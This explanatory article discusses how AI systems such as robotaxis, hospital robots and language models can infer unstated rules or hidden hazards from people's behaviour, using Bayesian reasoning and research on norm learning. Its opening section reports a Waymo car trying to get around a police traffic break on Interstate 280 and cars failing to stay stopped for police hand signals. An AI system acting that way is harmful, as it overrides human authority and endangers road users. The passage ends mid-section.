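# When an AI should treat what surrounding people are doing as evidence of a rule or an emergency

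## What can the behaviour of people nearby tell an AI?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that works among people, such as a driverless taxi or a hospital delivery robot, will sometimes see the people around it all stop, queue, step aside or leave in a situation its instructions don't cover. Their behaviour is evidence, because they may know of a rule or a danger that the system does not. But the evidence is ambiguous, because people act alike for many other reasons. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and roboticists have each studied part of this problem, often without AI in mind, and driverless cars have now made it a practical matter for regulators.

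### A traffic break on Interstate 280

On Friday, 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) had to clear debris from the northbound lanes of Interstate 280, a freeway in San Francisco. Officers used a routine traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them and hold it until the road ahead is clear. The human drivers stopped, but a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached the stopped traffic and tried to pass it. Potter gives the fullest account in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, based on a video shot from the first row of traffic and on what the CHP told a local television station. The car edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo moved back into the stopped lane. The CHP had not been in touch with Waymo, so the officers improvised their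 block.

In other accounts, the car went faster and further. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it speeding past traffic, coming dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point switching on its turn signal. In *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026), it tried to blast past two patrol cars in the fast lane and then to get around the one that swerved. The headline *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) makes a stronger claim than the summary beneath it, in which the car only "tried getting around" the police. Maxwell and Barmann also put the incident in the following week, perhaps because a television station shared the video on Tuesday the 10th. The safest reading is that the car tried to pass and the police prevented it. None of these accounts reveals how the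 software interpreted the stopped cars, the patrol cars or the gap, and several different faults could have produced the same movements.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, then barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The order took effect on 11 November and became public on the 17th. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the statement in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives repeated entries into active construction zones as the reason. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, which Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates to 5 November. The traffic break incident on Interstate 280 also contributed, a DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard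 to Public Safety’*. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May after similar entries and resumed them in late July with updated software. To get the ban lifted, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

Waymo went beyond the order and took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide, while its service on surface streets continued (TechSpot, *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*). On 20 November the company announced two safety recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the traffic-control fault is that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals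 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The freeway fault still had no final remedy on 28 November, when Hale described the filing (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

### Why people act alike

A police hand signal is an instruction to drivers, while standing traffic is indirect evidence of what lies ahead. A driver ten rows back on Interstate 280 could probably see neither the debris nor the patrol cars, but would still have concluded from the brake lights that something was in the way. The driver relied on social information, which an agent gets by watching what others do, and did well enough with almost no private information about the obstruction. Private information is what an agent knows from its own sensors, instructions and reasoning.

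A driver who sees brake lights ahead cannot tell from them why the other drivers stopped. Coordinated behaviour has at least five possible causes, which call for different responses, so an AI system that notices the behaviour still has to work out the cause.

People may be following an unstated rule. In a clinic where patients take a paper number on arrival, a robot that rolls straight to the desk has broken a rule that nobody told it about. It should comply or ask a member of staff, and remember the rule, since it will probably still hold tomorrow.

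People nearby may be reacting to a hidden danger, such as a smell of gas that a robot has no sensor for. The robot should then keep clear and find out where the danger is, but it need not copy what the people do. If they are leaving by a narrow staircase, for example, a robot that joins them may block it. Once the leak is repaired, the earlier evacuation is no longer a reason to avoid the area.

A shared goal can produce the same rush. For example, fifty passengers might hurry across a station because their train has changed platforms. They have information that the robot lacks, but it affects only their plans, so the robot just has to stay out of their way.

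Coincidence explains more shared behaviour than one might expect, because an AI that watches people all day will see many chance matches. For example, four office workers might stand up within the same minute, each for their own reason. The AI does not need to respond, and watching a little longer will usually show whether the behaviour was a coincidence, because chance matches seldom last.

The last cause is copying. One pedestrian stops and looks up, a second looks up because the first did, and soon there is a crowd of twenty. The size of that crowd doesn't indicate how much its members know, so an AI needs to find out who acted first and what that person could see.

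People's behaviour can have several causes at once. On Interstate 280 the debris was a danger, and because of it the officers had imposed a temporary rule that drivers stay behind the patrol cars. The rule applied to every driver, including one with a clear view of an empty lane. Drivers further back stopped because the car in front was in the way. An automated system in that position that concluded only that there was a danger might reasonably go on with care if its sensors showed a free path, but if it concluded that there was a rule, it would have to wait.

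### What people do and what they expect

Rules are the hardest of the five to recognise because they depend largely on what people think. Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people in a setting do, from injunctive norms, which are what people there think one ought to do and may enforce with a penalty or rebuke. Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren drew this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), a study of littering. Most people disapprove of litter, yet visitors dropped more of it in a littered place than in a clean one, so what others had visibly done influenced them despite what others thought right. An AI watching the littered place through a camera could correctly infer that people litter there, but if it took their behaviour as evidence of the rule, it would wrongly infer that they approve of littering.

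The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms more exactly in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She is concerned with situations in which each person's interest partly conflicts with everyone else's, as in a queue, where everyone would like to go first. On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. Each must believe that enough of the others follow it, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. Each must also believe that enough of the others expect him or her to follow it, and are perhaps ready to punish a breach, which she calls a normative expectation. Someone who waited in the queue yesterday may push to the front today if he or she no longer holds both beliefs. A norm can therefore exist in a group that is not currently obeying it, because its members know the rule and would follow it if they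 thought the others would.

This definition excludes much uniform behaviour. People open umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do or think, so a street full of umbrellas is evidence of rain but not of a norm. The definition also excludes the traffic break, because a police order binds a driver even if every other driver ignores it. Both behaviours look as regular as queuing, but people in a queue would behave differently if their expectations changed. An observer can't see this from an orderly queue alone. A rebuke to someone who pushes in, or an apology from someone who stepped ahead by mistake, gives the observer more evidence.

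In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is the pull to meet other people's expectations and so keep their acceptance. In their experiment, students judged the lengths of lines after other people gave plainly wrong answers. Students who answered face to face with the group made more errors than students who sat behind partitions and answered anonymously by pressing a button. Errors rose much further when the experimenters promised a prize to the most accurate groups, which gave each member a reason not to let the others down. Some errors remained even when students answered anonymously, which Deutsch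 and Gerard took as a sign that some students had used the others' answers as information about the lines.

An AI system needs the same distinction, though its reasons for seeking acceptance may have little in common with a student's. Informational influence should change what the system believes, and should fade as the system's own information improves. Normative influence affects what the system does. A robot that takes a number at the clinic because the patients would otherwise object has a sound reason to do so, and it doesn't need to believe that the order of service reflects anything deeper. But the wish to fit in should not change what the system reports as fact. If it called the shorter line longer because everyone else did, it would give up its private information and gain nothing.

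### Bayes' rule and the three drivers

How far social information should move a belief is a question for probability theory, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and an observation E it reads

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of making the observation if the hypothesis is true.

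Suppose a driverless car is following three other cars along an ordinary road, and there may be a hazard ahead that its sensors cannot detect, such as a patch of oil. Such hazards are rare, so the prior probability of one is 1%. Each driver ahead swerves with probability 0.9 if the hazard exists and 0.1 if it does not, since people sometimes swerve for other reasons. All three drivers swerve, and they act independently, meaning that once it is known whether the hazard exists, one driver's swerve does not change the probability that another swerves.

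Of 100,000 such stretches of road, 1,000 would have the hazard, and all three drivers would swerve on 729 of those, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.729. All three would also swerve on 99 of the 99,000 stretches without a hazard. That makes 828 stretches where all three swerve, so when the car sees this happen, the posterior probability of a hazard is 729/828, or about 88%.

The same sum is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and for one swerve it is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Bayes' rule then becomes

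posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the drivers act independently, the ratios multiply, so three swerves have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 729 to 99, which is again 88%. The probability of a hazard is only about 8% after one swerve, 45% after two, and above 98% after four. A driver who goes straight on has a ratio of 1/9, which cancels one swerve, so two swerves and one car that holds its course give the same 8% as a single swerve.

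An AI's private information adds one more factor to the calculation. Suppose the car in the example has a scanner that detects the hazard half the time and never reports one that isn't there. A clear scan then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and after three swerves it lowers the probability of a hazard from 88% to about 79%, provided the scanner's misses are independent of the drivers' behaviour. If the scanner detects 99 in 100 such hazards, a clear scan lowers the probability to 7%. To do this calculation, a system needs an estimate of how often its own sensors miss hazards.

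The answer also depends on the assumed numbers. With a prior of one in a thousand, three swerves give a probability of 42% instead of 88%. The figure of 0.1 is more doubtful than the prior, because it has to cover every cause of swerving other than the hazard. Where a double-parked van gives drivers an everyday reason to pull out, the chance of a swerve without any hidden hazard might be 0.5. Each swerve then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and all three together leave the probability below 6%. The calculation also assumes that the drivers swerve independently. If the second and third merely followed the first, three swerves are no more evidence than one. Even at 88%, whether to brake also depends on how much harm a false alarm and a miss would each do.

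## How can an AI infer an unstated rule from what people do?

The car behind the three swerving drivers only had to decide whether there was a hazard ahead. A rule is harder to infer, since people may behave the same way simply because they want to. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, imagine a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country. One diner carries a tray to a return rack at the far end of the room. A second diner leaves without returning a tray, and a third loudly scolds the second. The visitor can't tell from the first diner's behaviour alone whether that diner was obeying a rule or just likes tidiness.

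### A liking or a rule?

A 2019 conference paper, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, gives a similar example. On a warm day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line to buy it, but only standing in line is a norm, since nobody demands that others eat ice cream. One clue is that people rebuke anyone who pushes in. Another is that waiting inconveniences each person, who would rather be served on arrival, but benefits the others. A third is that people wait in much the same way but eat in many different ways.

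An act that takes more effort is better evidence of a rule because people are less likely to do it without one. Suppose a robot that clears tables in a cafeteria starts with a 10% probability that diners must return their trays. If the rack is beside the exit, perhaps six diners in ten would use it without a rule and nine in ten with one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so one returned tray raises the probability to 14%. If the rack is at the far end of the cafeteria, perhaps one diner in ten would use it without a rule and eight in ten with one. The ratio is then 8, so one returned tray raises the probability to 47%.

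The second diner's abandoned tray has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, which lowers the probability to 16%. Suppose other diners scold someone for three abandoned trays in ten where the rule exists, and for one in a hundred where it does not. The scolding then has a ratio of 30 and raises the probability to 86%. Researchers call a penalty or rebuke for breaking a norm a sanction. In this example, a breach and a sanction together have a ratio of 6.7, so they support the rule almost as strongly as a returned tray does.

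Trays returned by different people are also stronger evidence of a rule than trays returned by one person. A regular who returns a tray four days running may just be tidy, so the robot learns little more about the rule after the first day. Suppose one diner in ten always returns trays without a rule, and eight in ten would with one. Four trays from the same regular then have a likelihood ratio of 8, the same as one tray. Four trays from four strangers have a ratio of 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096, because each stranger's habits are independent of the others', while a rule would apply to all of them.

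That figure assumes that the four people have no other reason to go to the rack. If they were all heading for a door beside it, that would explain why they took their trays there. A detour to the rack is stronger evidence of a rule when people with different goals make it. If someone hurrying for a train and someone leaving by the opposite exit both do so, a shared goal can hardly be the reason.

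### How people tell the difference

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In their models, an actor can comply with a possible norm or break it, and a judge who sees a breach can object or stay silent. Each of them also has a desire about the outcome. The models differ in how the norm, the desires and the actions connect:

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also influences their actions directly, for example because they expect a rebuke.
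- In the joint-effect model, norms and desires both influence actions, but a norm leaves desires unchanged. People may return trays that they would rather leave.
- In the desire-mediation model, a norm influences actions only by changing what people want.

Two reduced models left out either the norm or the desires.

The 200 participants, recruited online in the United States, read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table without knowing that Casey is watching. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. For each story, Tan and Ong divided the participants at random into five groups. Four groups judged components of the problem, such as how likely the norm was before anyone acted, or how likely Casey was to object if the norm existed and Casey wanted the tray returned. Tan and Ong used these judgements in the models to calculate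 what an observer should conclude after each action, then compared the results with the fifth group's conclusions.

Like the robot in the cafeteria, the fifth group judged the norm less likely after a breach and more likely again after an objection to the breach. The table gives the correlation between each model's conclusions and the group's, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| Model | Tray story | Litter story |
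|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The component judgements supported the fully connected model in both stories. Participants thought a norm would change what Bailey and Casey wanted, which the joint-effect model rules out. They also thought it would change what the two did even if their desires stayed the same, which the desire-mediation model rules out. Yet in the tray story, the fully connected model predicted the final judgements worst of the three, and no better than the model with no norm. Tan and Ong found this hard to interpret. They suggest that people's intuitive theories of norms vary too much for average judgements to identify a single model. Many participants were also sure of the norm before they saw anyone act, so seeing a tray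 returned could do little to increase their confidence.

The litter story distinguished the models better, probably because bans tend to forbid things people want to do. The desire-mediation model explained Avery's littering mainly by a desire to litter, so it gave the norm a higher probability than participants did.

The experiment is good evidence that people combine what they see several others do, and weaker evidence for any one account of how norms work. The choice of model would still affect what a machine infers. For example, if the first diner says she enjoys returning her tray, the joint-effect model lowers the probability of a rule, because her enjoyment explains why she returned it. In the fully connected model, she may have come to enjoy it because of the rule, so her remark lowers that probability less.

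### Learning 68 possible rules at once

Tan later helped build the same idea into software that acts on what it infers. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) simulates a small community of agents that gather apples, have their own territories and share a river. The apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply only to one of these roles.

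A norm in this world is a yes-or-no test of what an agent has done. A prohibition consists of an action and an effect that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move onto a square that holds apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

The learner starts by giving every norm a low probability and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule each time the others act. In principle it should do this for every possible set of norms, but the simulation's 68 candidate norms make 2^68 sets, or about 300 billion billion. That is too many to update, so Oldenburg and Tan update the probability of each norm separately, as though it were the only one in force.

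To estimate how likely an action would be under a norm, the learner plans from the other agent's point of view. It estimates the value Q of each available action to an agent that respects the norm, and assumes that the agent picks an action with probability proportional to e^Q. The agent is therefore more likely to pick better actions, but it can still make mistakes.

This formula gives more weight to compliance when the agent gives up more by complying. Suppose an agent can cut through a neighbour's orchard or go round it. Cutting through is worth 2 points more than going round if there is no norm against it, and 2 points less if there is. The agent then goes round with probability 0.12 without the norm and 0.88 with it, a likelihood ratio of 7.4. If cutting through were worth only 0.1 points more without the norm, and still 2 points less with it, the agent would go round nearly half the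 time without the norm, and the ratio would fall to 1.9.

Once the agent has a probability for each norm, it must decide which ones to obey. Oldenburg and Tan tried two methods. With thresholding, the agent obeys every norm whose probability is above a fixed level. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys those for a few steps and draws again. Thresholding makes behaviour steadier, while sampling leads the agent to try out norms it is unsure of. However, a single threshold doesn't account for the stakes. If two possible rules each have a 20% chance of being real, a hospital robot should probably obey the one about sterile areas but can ignore the one about trays.

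In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 95%. By the end, the learner had learned 83% of the norms on average. Earlier methods, which learn habits by trial and error, needed millions of steps.

But the learner also inferred many norms that did not exist. Only 32% of the norms it had learned by the end were real. More observation had lowered this share from 47% a quarter of the way through, when the learner had found only a quarter of the norms in force. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the learned norms were real at the end.

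The learner inferred some false norms because certain situations never arose. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden above that level. Other false norms arose because the learner took the shortcut of updating each norm separately. A rule that applies when the river is 30% dirty and a similar rule that applies at 40% may both fit the same behaviour. In a full calculation, confidence in one would reduce the need for the other, but separate updates raise confidence in both.

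The learner missed real norms too. Farmers were obliged to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners to do it and often failed. The learner gave this obligation a probability of only 40% on average, because its calculation treated each failure as evidence that the obligation didn't exist. People know that an obligation can be hard to fulfil, and a better learner would need to allow for that.

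### When the others are guessing too

Oldenburg and Tan's method assumes that all the agents share the same norms and that everyone except the learner already knows them. Because of the second assumption, the learner doesn't have to work out what each of the others believes, but Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that this assumption may be false.

Suppose an office has just moved to a new building, nobody knows its rules yet, and a few people happen to go up by the left-hand staircase. A newcomer who assumes that they know the building will infer a rule and go up on the left as well. The others then see one more person apparently obeying a rule, and become surer that it exists. But people who are only guessing are equally likely to act this way whether or not there is a rule, so their behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the newcomer no evidence of one.

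Oldenburg and Tan tested a group of three learners with no experienced agents. The learners tried out norms, watched one another and settled on a shared set, though many of those norms served no purpose. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) also warns that such learners may acquire useless or even irrational norms.

The learners' mistaken guess can become true because norms, on Bicchieri's definition, depend on people's expectations. Once everyone in the office expects the others to go up on the left, and thinks that the others expect it too, the rule is real. People who infer it a month later are then right, even though the first to infer it were wrong. A mistaken guess about a hazard would have stayed wrong, because believing there is oil on a road doesn't put it there. Robots that learned from one another could start a rule in the same way as the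 people in the office, without any person having wanted it.

A group can also lose its rules as its members are replaced. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one at its death with a novice. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a novice often had only one agent to learn it from. The agents also redrew their norms every ten steps and could drop a long task halfway through, which left the next generation with less evidence that the duty existed.

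### Learning from rebukes

Sanctions are most useful as evidence of a rule when many people break it, because behaviour alone is then weak evidence. *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) simulated a restaurant with 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and four waiters who sometimes rebuked the non-tippers. An observer who only counted the tips would have had little reason to suspect a rule.

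If a rule forbids an act, the act comes shortly before the rebuke and is fairly easy to find. A rule that requires an act is harder to identify, because the rebuke is for something a person did not do. The algorithm of Savarimuthu and colleagues finds the missing act by comparing sequences of events. It first looks for steps shared by the sequences that led to a rebuke, such as paying and then leaving. It then searches the sequences without a rebuke for longer ones that contain the same steps, such as paying, tipping and leaving. The extra step, tipping, becomes a candidate rule. The comparison often produces several candidates, so the agent asks a neighbour whether its best candidate is really a rule.

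The algorithm worked better when it used more of the events before each rebuke. Using only the last event, it identified tipping as the sole candidate in 5% of attempts and missed tipping altogether in 30%. Tipping was the sole candidate in 55% of attempts with three events and in 85% with five. Using ten events brought no further improvement, because a customer did at most five things before a rebuke.

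Savarimuthu and colleagues also had the waiters stop their rebukes for 300 steps. Within 200 steps all the agents had dropped the tipping rule, and they relearned it after the rebukes resumed. Dropping it was reasonable because 21 customers were still leaving no tip and nobody objected. But a lack of rebukes is evidence against a rule only when someone has broken it. If everyone complies, there is nothing to rebuke, so an agent that forgets rules this way would first forget the rules people follow most.

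*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* notes that people seldom praise each other for ordinary compliance, such as standing in line, and that people who comply with a prohibition usually do nothing an observer could notice. A robot could therefore watch a corridor for a week, see nobody smoke, and still not know whether smoking is forbidden there or nobody wanted to smoke.

A rebuke can also express one person's private view. A waiter may be angry about a missing tip in a restaurant where nobody else minds. To find out whether the rule is shared, an observer can check whether other people make the same complaint or bystanders take the waiter's side. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls distinguishing an individual's norms from a society's an open problem.

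### Seeing rules that do not exist

Young children infer rules readily. Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from an adult's action even though the adult gave no sign, in words or behaviour, that there was one. The children even enforced these supposed norms when other people broke them. Schmidt and colleagues call children of this age "promiscuous normativists".

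In Bayesian terms, such a child either starts with a high probability that there is a rule or underestimates how often adults act without one. Children do treat a rule differently from a preference when someone states which it is. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021), 104 children aged three and a half were asked to help set up a tea party. They gave up their own choice more often when someone endorsed another item as the conventional one than when the person just said they liked it, whether that person was an adult or a child.

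A tendency to see too many rules does a child little harm, since adults can correct the mistakes. Some engineers have deliberately given machines a similar tendency. Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that watches others do a task and treats each action it sees as obligatory in that situation. If it later sees someone act differently in the same situation, it treats both actions as permitted. It treats everything it has not seen as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, the learner completed its shopping without breaking any norms and learned faster than standard methods.

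Scheutz and Little acknowledge that a supposed obligation may just be the best way to do the task, so their learner does not distinguish rules from preferences or convenience. A robot in a supermarket loses little by taking the usual route to the baskets, but in a fire the confusion could matter a great deal, because the learner would treat an emergency exit as forbidden if it had never seen anyone use it. Enforcing a false rule, as the three-year-olds did, would be worse than obeying it, because it would impose the mistake on other people.

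### Language models as newcomers

Large language models are trained on a lot of text about human customs, so a fair test of whether they can infer norms has to use rules they could not have learned in training. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 arbitrary rules, such as leaving only by the left-hand door, moving only on even-numbered turns or queuing in a zigzag. They placed each model in a simulated café, bank or similar setting, in a community of six to ten agents. A red cross appeared on any agent that broke the rule. The model had 200 steps to work out the rule, and then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

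Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best of the models tested, succeeding in 55.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in inferring the rule. The human score of 88% shows that people can learn these rules, but it counts only the best participant for each rule, so an average person would score lower.

The models learned most from penalties for their own mistakes, less from penalties that other agents received, and hardly anything from other agents' compliance. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, stated that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 moves that broke this rule, and none received a penalty. Every breach of a real rule brought a red cross, so one unpenalized move should have been enough to rule it out. The model changed its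 answer only after it received a penalty for its own move. A care robot that learned this way would have to break most of a ward's customs before it learned them.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that language models also infer too much. In their experiment, a small model joined two other models in a debate about exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule, such as replacing a common word with an invented one. Otherwise they replied "No response." The newcomer largely failed to learn the rules when it had only a memory of past debates. It did better when Wynn and colleagues added a component that edited its messages to fit the community's norms.

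Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. They could in principle have told the habits from the rule, because members who lacked a habit still got answers. The newcomers kept copying even when Wynn and colleagues capped replies at 200 words and introduced habits that used up words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Their accuracy and compliance both fell steeply. By contrast, children in earlier studies copied pointless actions less when copying had a drawback.

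Li and colleagues found less copying in NormGym. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that brought no penalty. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. The test was easier, though, because the model had already mastered these rules and the sanctions were much clearer. A red cross appears on the offender at once, whereas "No response" doesn't show which part of a message was at fault. Human disapproval is often more like the silence, because people tend to turn away without explaining why.

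Researchers who study groups of language models face the same problem as the models: they have to work out whether shared behaviour reflects a rule. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that one line of work treats converging behaviour in repeated games as evidence that a norm has emerged. But agents can also converge because they want the same thing, like the people eating ice cream.

### Whom does the rule bind?

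An AI that has correctly inferred a rule must still find out whether the rule applies to it, because many rules bind only people in a certain role. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a classroom. An AI that assumed the same rules applied to everyone there would conclude that the teacher was breaking them, perhaps by speaking without raising a hand.

In one NormGym rule of this kind, agents in orange shirts leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.3% on the group of rules that includes this one, its lowest score on any group, and the best human participants reached only 67%. The group also contains rules about sharing space and filling seats in order, so not all of the difficulty comes from roles.

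In NormGym the newcomer at least belonged to one of the groups that it was watching. A robot in a clinic may see no other machine all day. For the rule about paper numbers, it needs to multiply two probabilities:

P(the rule binds the robot) = P(the rule exists) × P(the rule covers robots, if it exists)

Suppose the robot has watched enough patients to be 95% sure that they must take a number, and thinks there is a 50% chance that such a rule would also cover a delivery robot. The probability that the robot must take a number is then 47.5%. Watching another hundred patients could make it almost certain that patients must take a number, but would give it no evidence about whether the rule covers robots, so the probability could not rise above 50%.

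The robot needs other evidence about the second factor. One guide is the rule's purpose. Paper numbers share out the receptionist's time fairly, so a robot that needs the receptionist should probably take one. Visitors must disinfect their hands to protect patients from germs. The robot has no hands, but it can carry germs from ward to ward, so it probably needs some cleaning too. Another guide is how people who do similar work are treated. If porters with trolleys go straight to the desk and nobody objects, a robot that makes the same deliveries may also be exempt.

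Some mistakes about whom a rule covers are more serious than others. A robot that unnecessarily takes a number to wait in line loses a few minutes. But if a robot sees nurses walk in and out of a medicine storeroom all day without a rebuke and concludes that anyone may enter, it will go in without permission. It should therefore require stronger evidence to assume that it shares a permission than to obey a restriction.

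It is often best for the AI to ask. The agents in the simulated restaurant asked a neighbour only after they had worked out a possible rule, so they could ask a short, exact question. Similarly, a robot that has watched patients take numbers can ask the receptionist whether it needs one too.

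## How can an AI use people's reactions to something it cannot detect?

A driverless car travelling at 40 miles an hour can't ask the driver ahead why she braked, and it may have only a second or two to respond. Engineers have tried two ways of using other drivers' reactions. The car can infer what the drivers are probably reacting to, add it to its model of the road and plan around it, or it can copy what they do without working out why. Inferring the cause gives the car more information to plan with, but it works only for causes the designers thought of.

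### Drivers as sensors

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a crosswalk, and a car ahead in the next lane blocks its view of one side. If the car ahead stops, somebody is probably crossing in front of it. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) turned this guess into a calculation.

Afolabi and colleagues' driverless car keeps a map that divides the road into a grid of cells and gives the probability that each cell is occupied. The car's laser scanner cannot reach the cells behind another vehicle, so an ordinary map has no information about them. The driver of that vehicle can see them, so the researchers treat the driver's action as an observation and use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each hidden cell is occupied.

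Suppose drivers brake hard 60% of the time when a pedestrian is in a hidden cell of the map, and 10% of the time when the cell is empty, so hard braking has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the map starts the cell at 50%, a common way to mark an unknown cell, one driver's braking raises the probability of a pedestrian to 86%. But if a pedestrian is there on only one approach in fifty, the correct probability is 11%. A map that starts every hidden cell at 50% will therefore produce many false alarms.

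To find out how drivers react, Afolabi and colleagues had five people drive a simulated car toward a crosswalk for about an hour each. In half of the trials, a pedestrian came out from behind an obstacle such as a bus stop and crossed boldly, waited for the car to slow, or stood at the roadside. The sessions produced 1,440 approaches of five to ten seconds. An algorithm sorted the drivers' behaviour into ten typical actions, using their distance from the crosswalk and their speed and acceleration over the last half second. The model learned how often each action occurred when a given cell was occupied and when it was empty.

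In the test, the driverless car followed in the next lane with its view blocked. Afolabi and colleagues scored each map by how far its occupied and free cells were from the nearest matching cells in the true map, so a perfect map would score 0. The ordinary map scored 1.085 on average, and the map that used the driver's actions scored 0.169. The difference was largest at the start of an approach (1.863 against 0.218) and small by the end (0.377 against 0.289). These are large gains, but the model was trained and tested on the same five people.

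A second test used 346 video clips of real traffic, labeled with what the driver was doing. The model had to estimate where a hidden pedestrian was. Without any information about the driver, it gave the pedestrian's true position a probability of 0.064. The table shows how each driver action changed that probability.

| Driver's action | Probability at the pedestrian's true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
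| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car made the estimate four times better, while a car that was slowing down hardly helped. When the driver was moving fast, the model nearly ruled out the pedestrian's actual location. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of such examples. But a driver who hasn't noticed a pedestrian also drives fast, so a self-driving car should be more hesitant to infer a clear road from the absence of a reaction than to infer a blocked road from a reaction.

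The method also assumes the other driver is not reacting to the driverless car itself. If the driverless car drifted toward the next lane and the driver there braked to avoid it, the method would treat the braking as evidence of a pedestrian. Afolabi and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable in their set-up, where the driverless car is behind the other driver. It would be less reasonable at a junction where the two cars face each other.

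### Several drivers and several explanations

A driver who keeps a steady speed may be on an empty road or in the middle of flowing traffic. Averaging these possibilities would give a map in which every cell ahead of the driver is half occupied, which matches neither situation. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a model that produces several alternative maps, each with its own probability.

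The model is a neural network that matches one second of a driver's movements to one of 100 learned patterns. Each pattern corresponds to a map of the area ahead of that driver, 20 by 30 metres, divided into one-metre cells. During training, one part of the network receives both the movements and the true map, and learns to sort the examples into patterns. A second part receives only the movements and learns to predict which pattern the first part assigns. On the road, the car uses only the second part, which doesn't need the true map. For a driver who is braking, the most probable maps show something ahead. For a driver at a steady speed, the two most probable maps show an open lane and a lane full of traffic, sometimes with almost equal probabilities.

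Itkina and colleagues used real traffic recorded from above at a junction without traffic lights, so they knew what was in the areas each driver could not see. They trained the model on about 70,000 stretches of driving and tested it on almost 10,000 others from the same junction.

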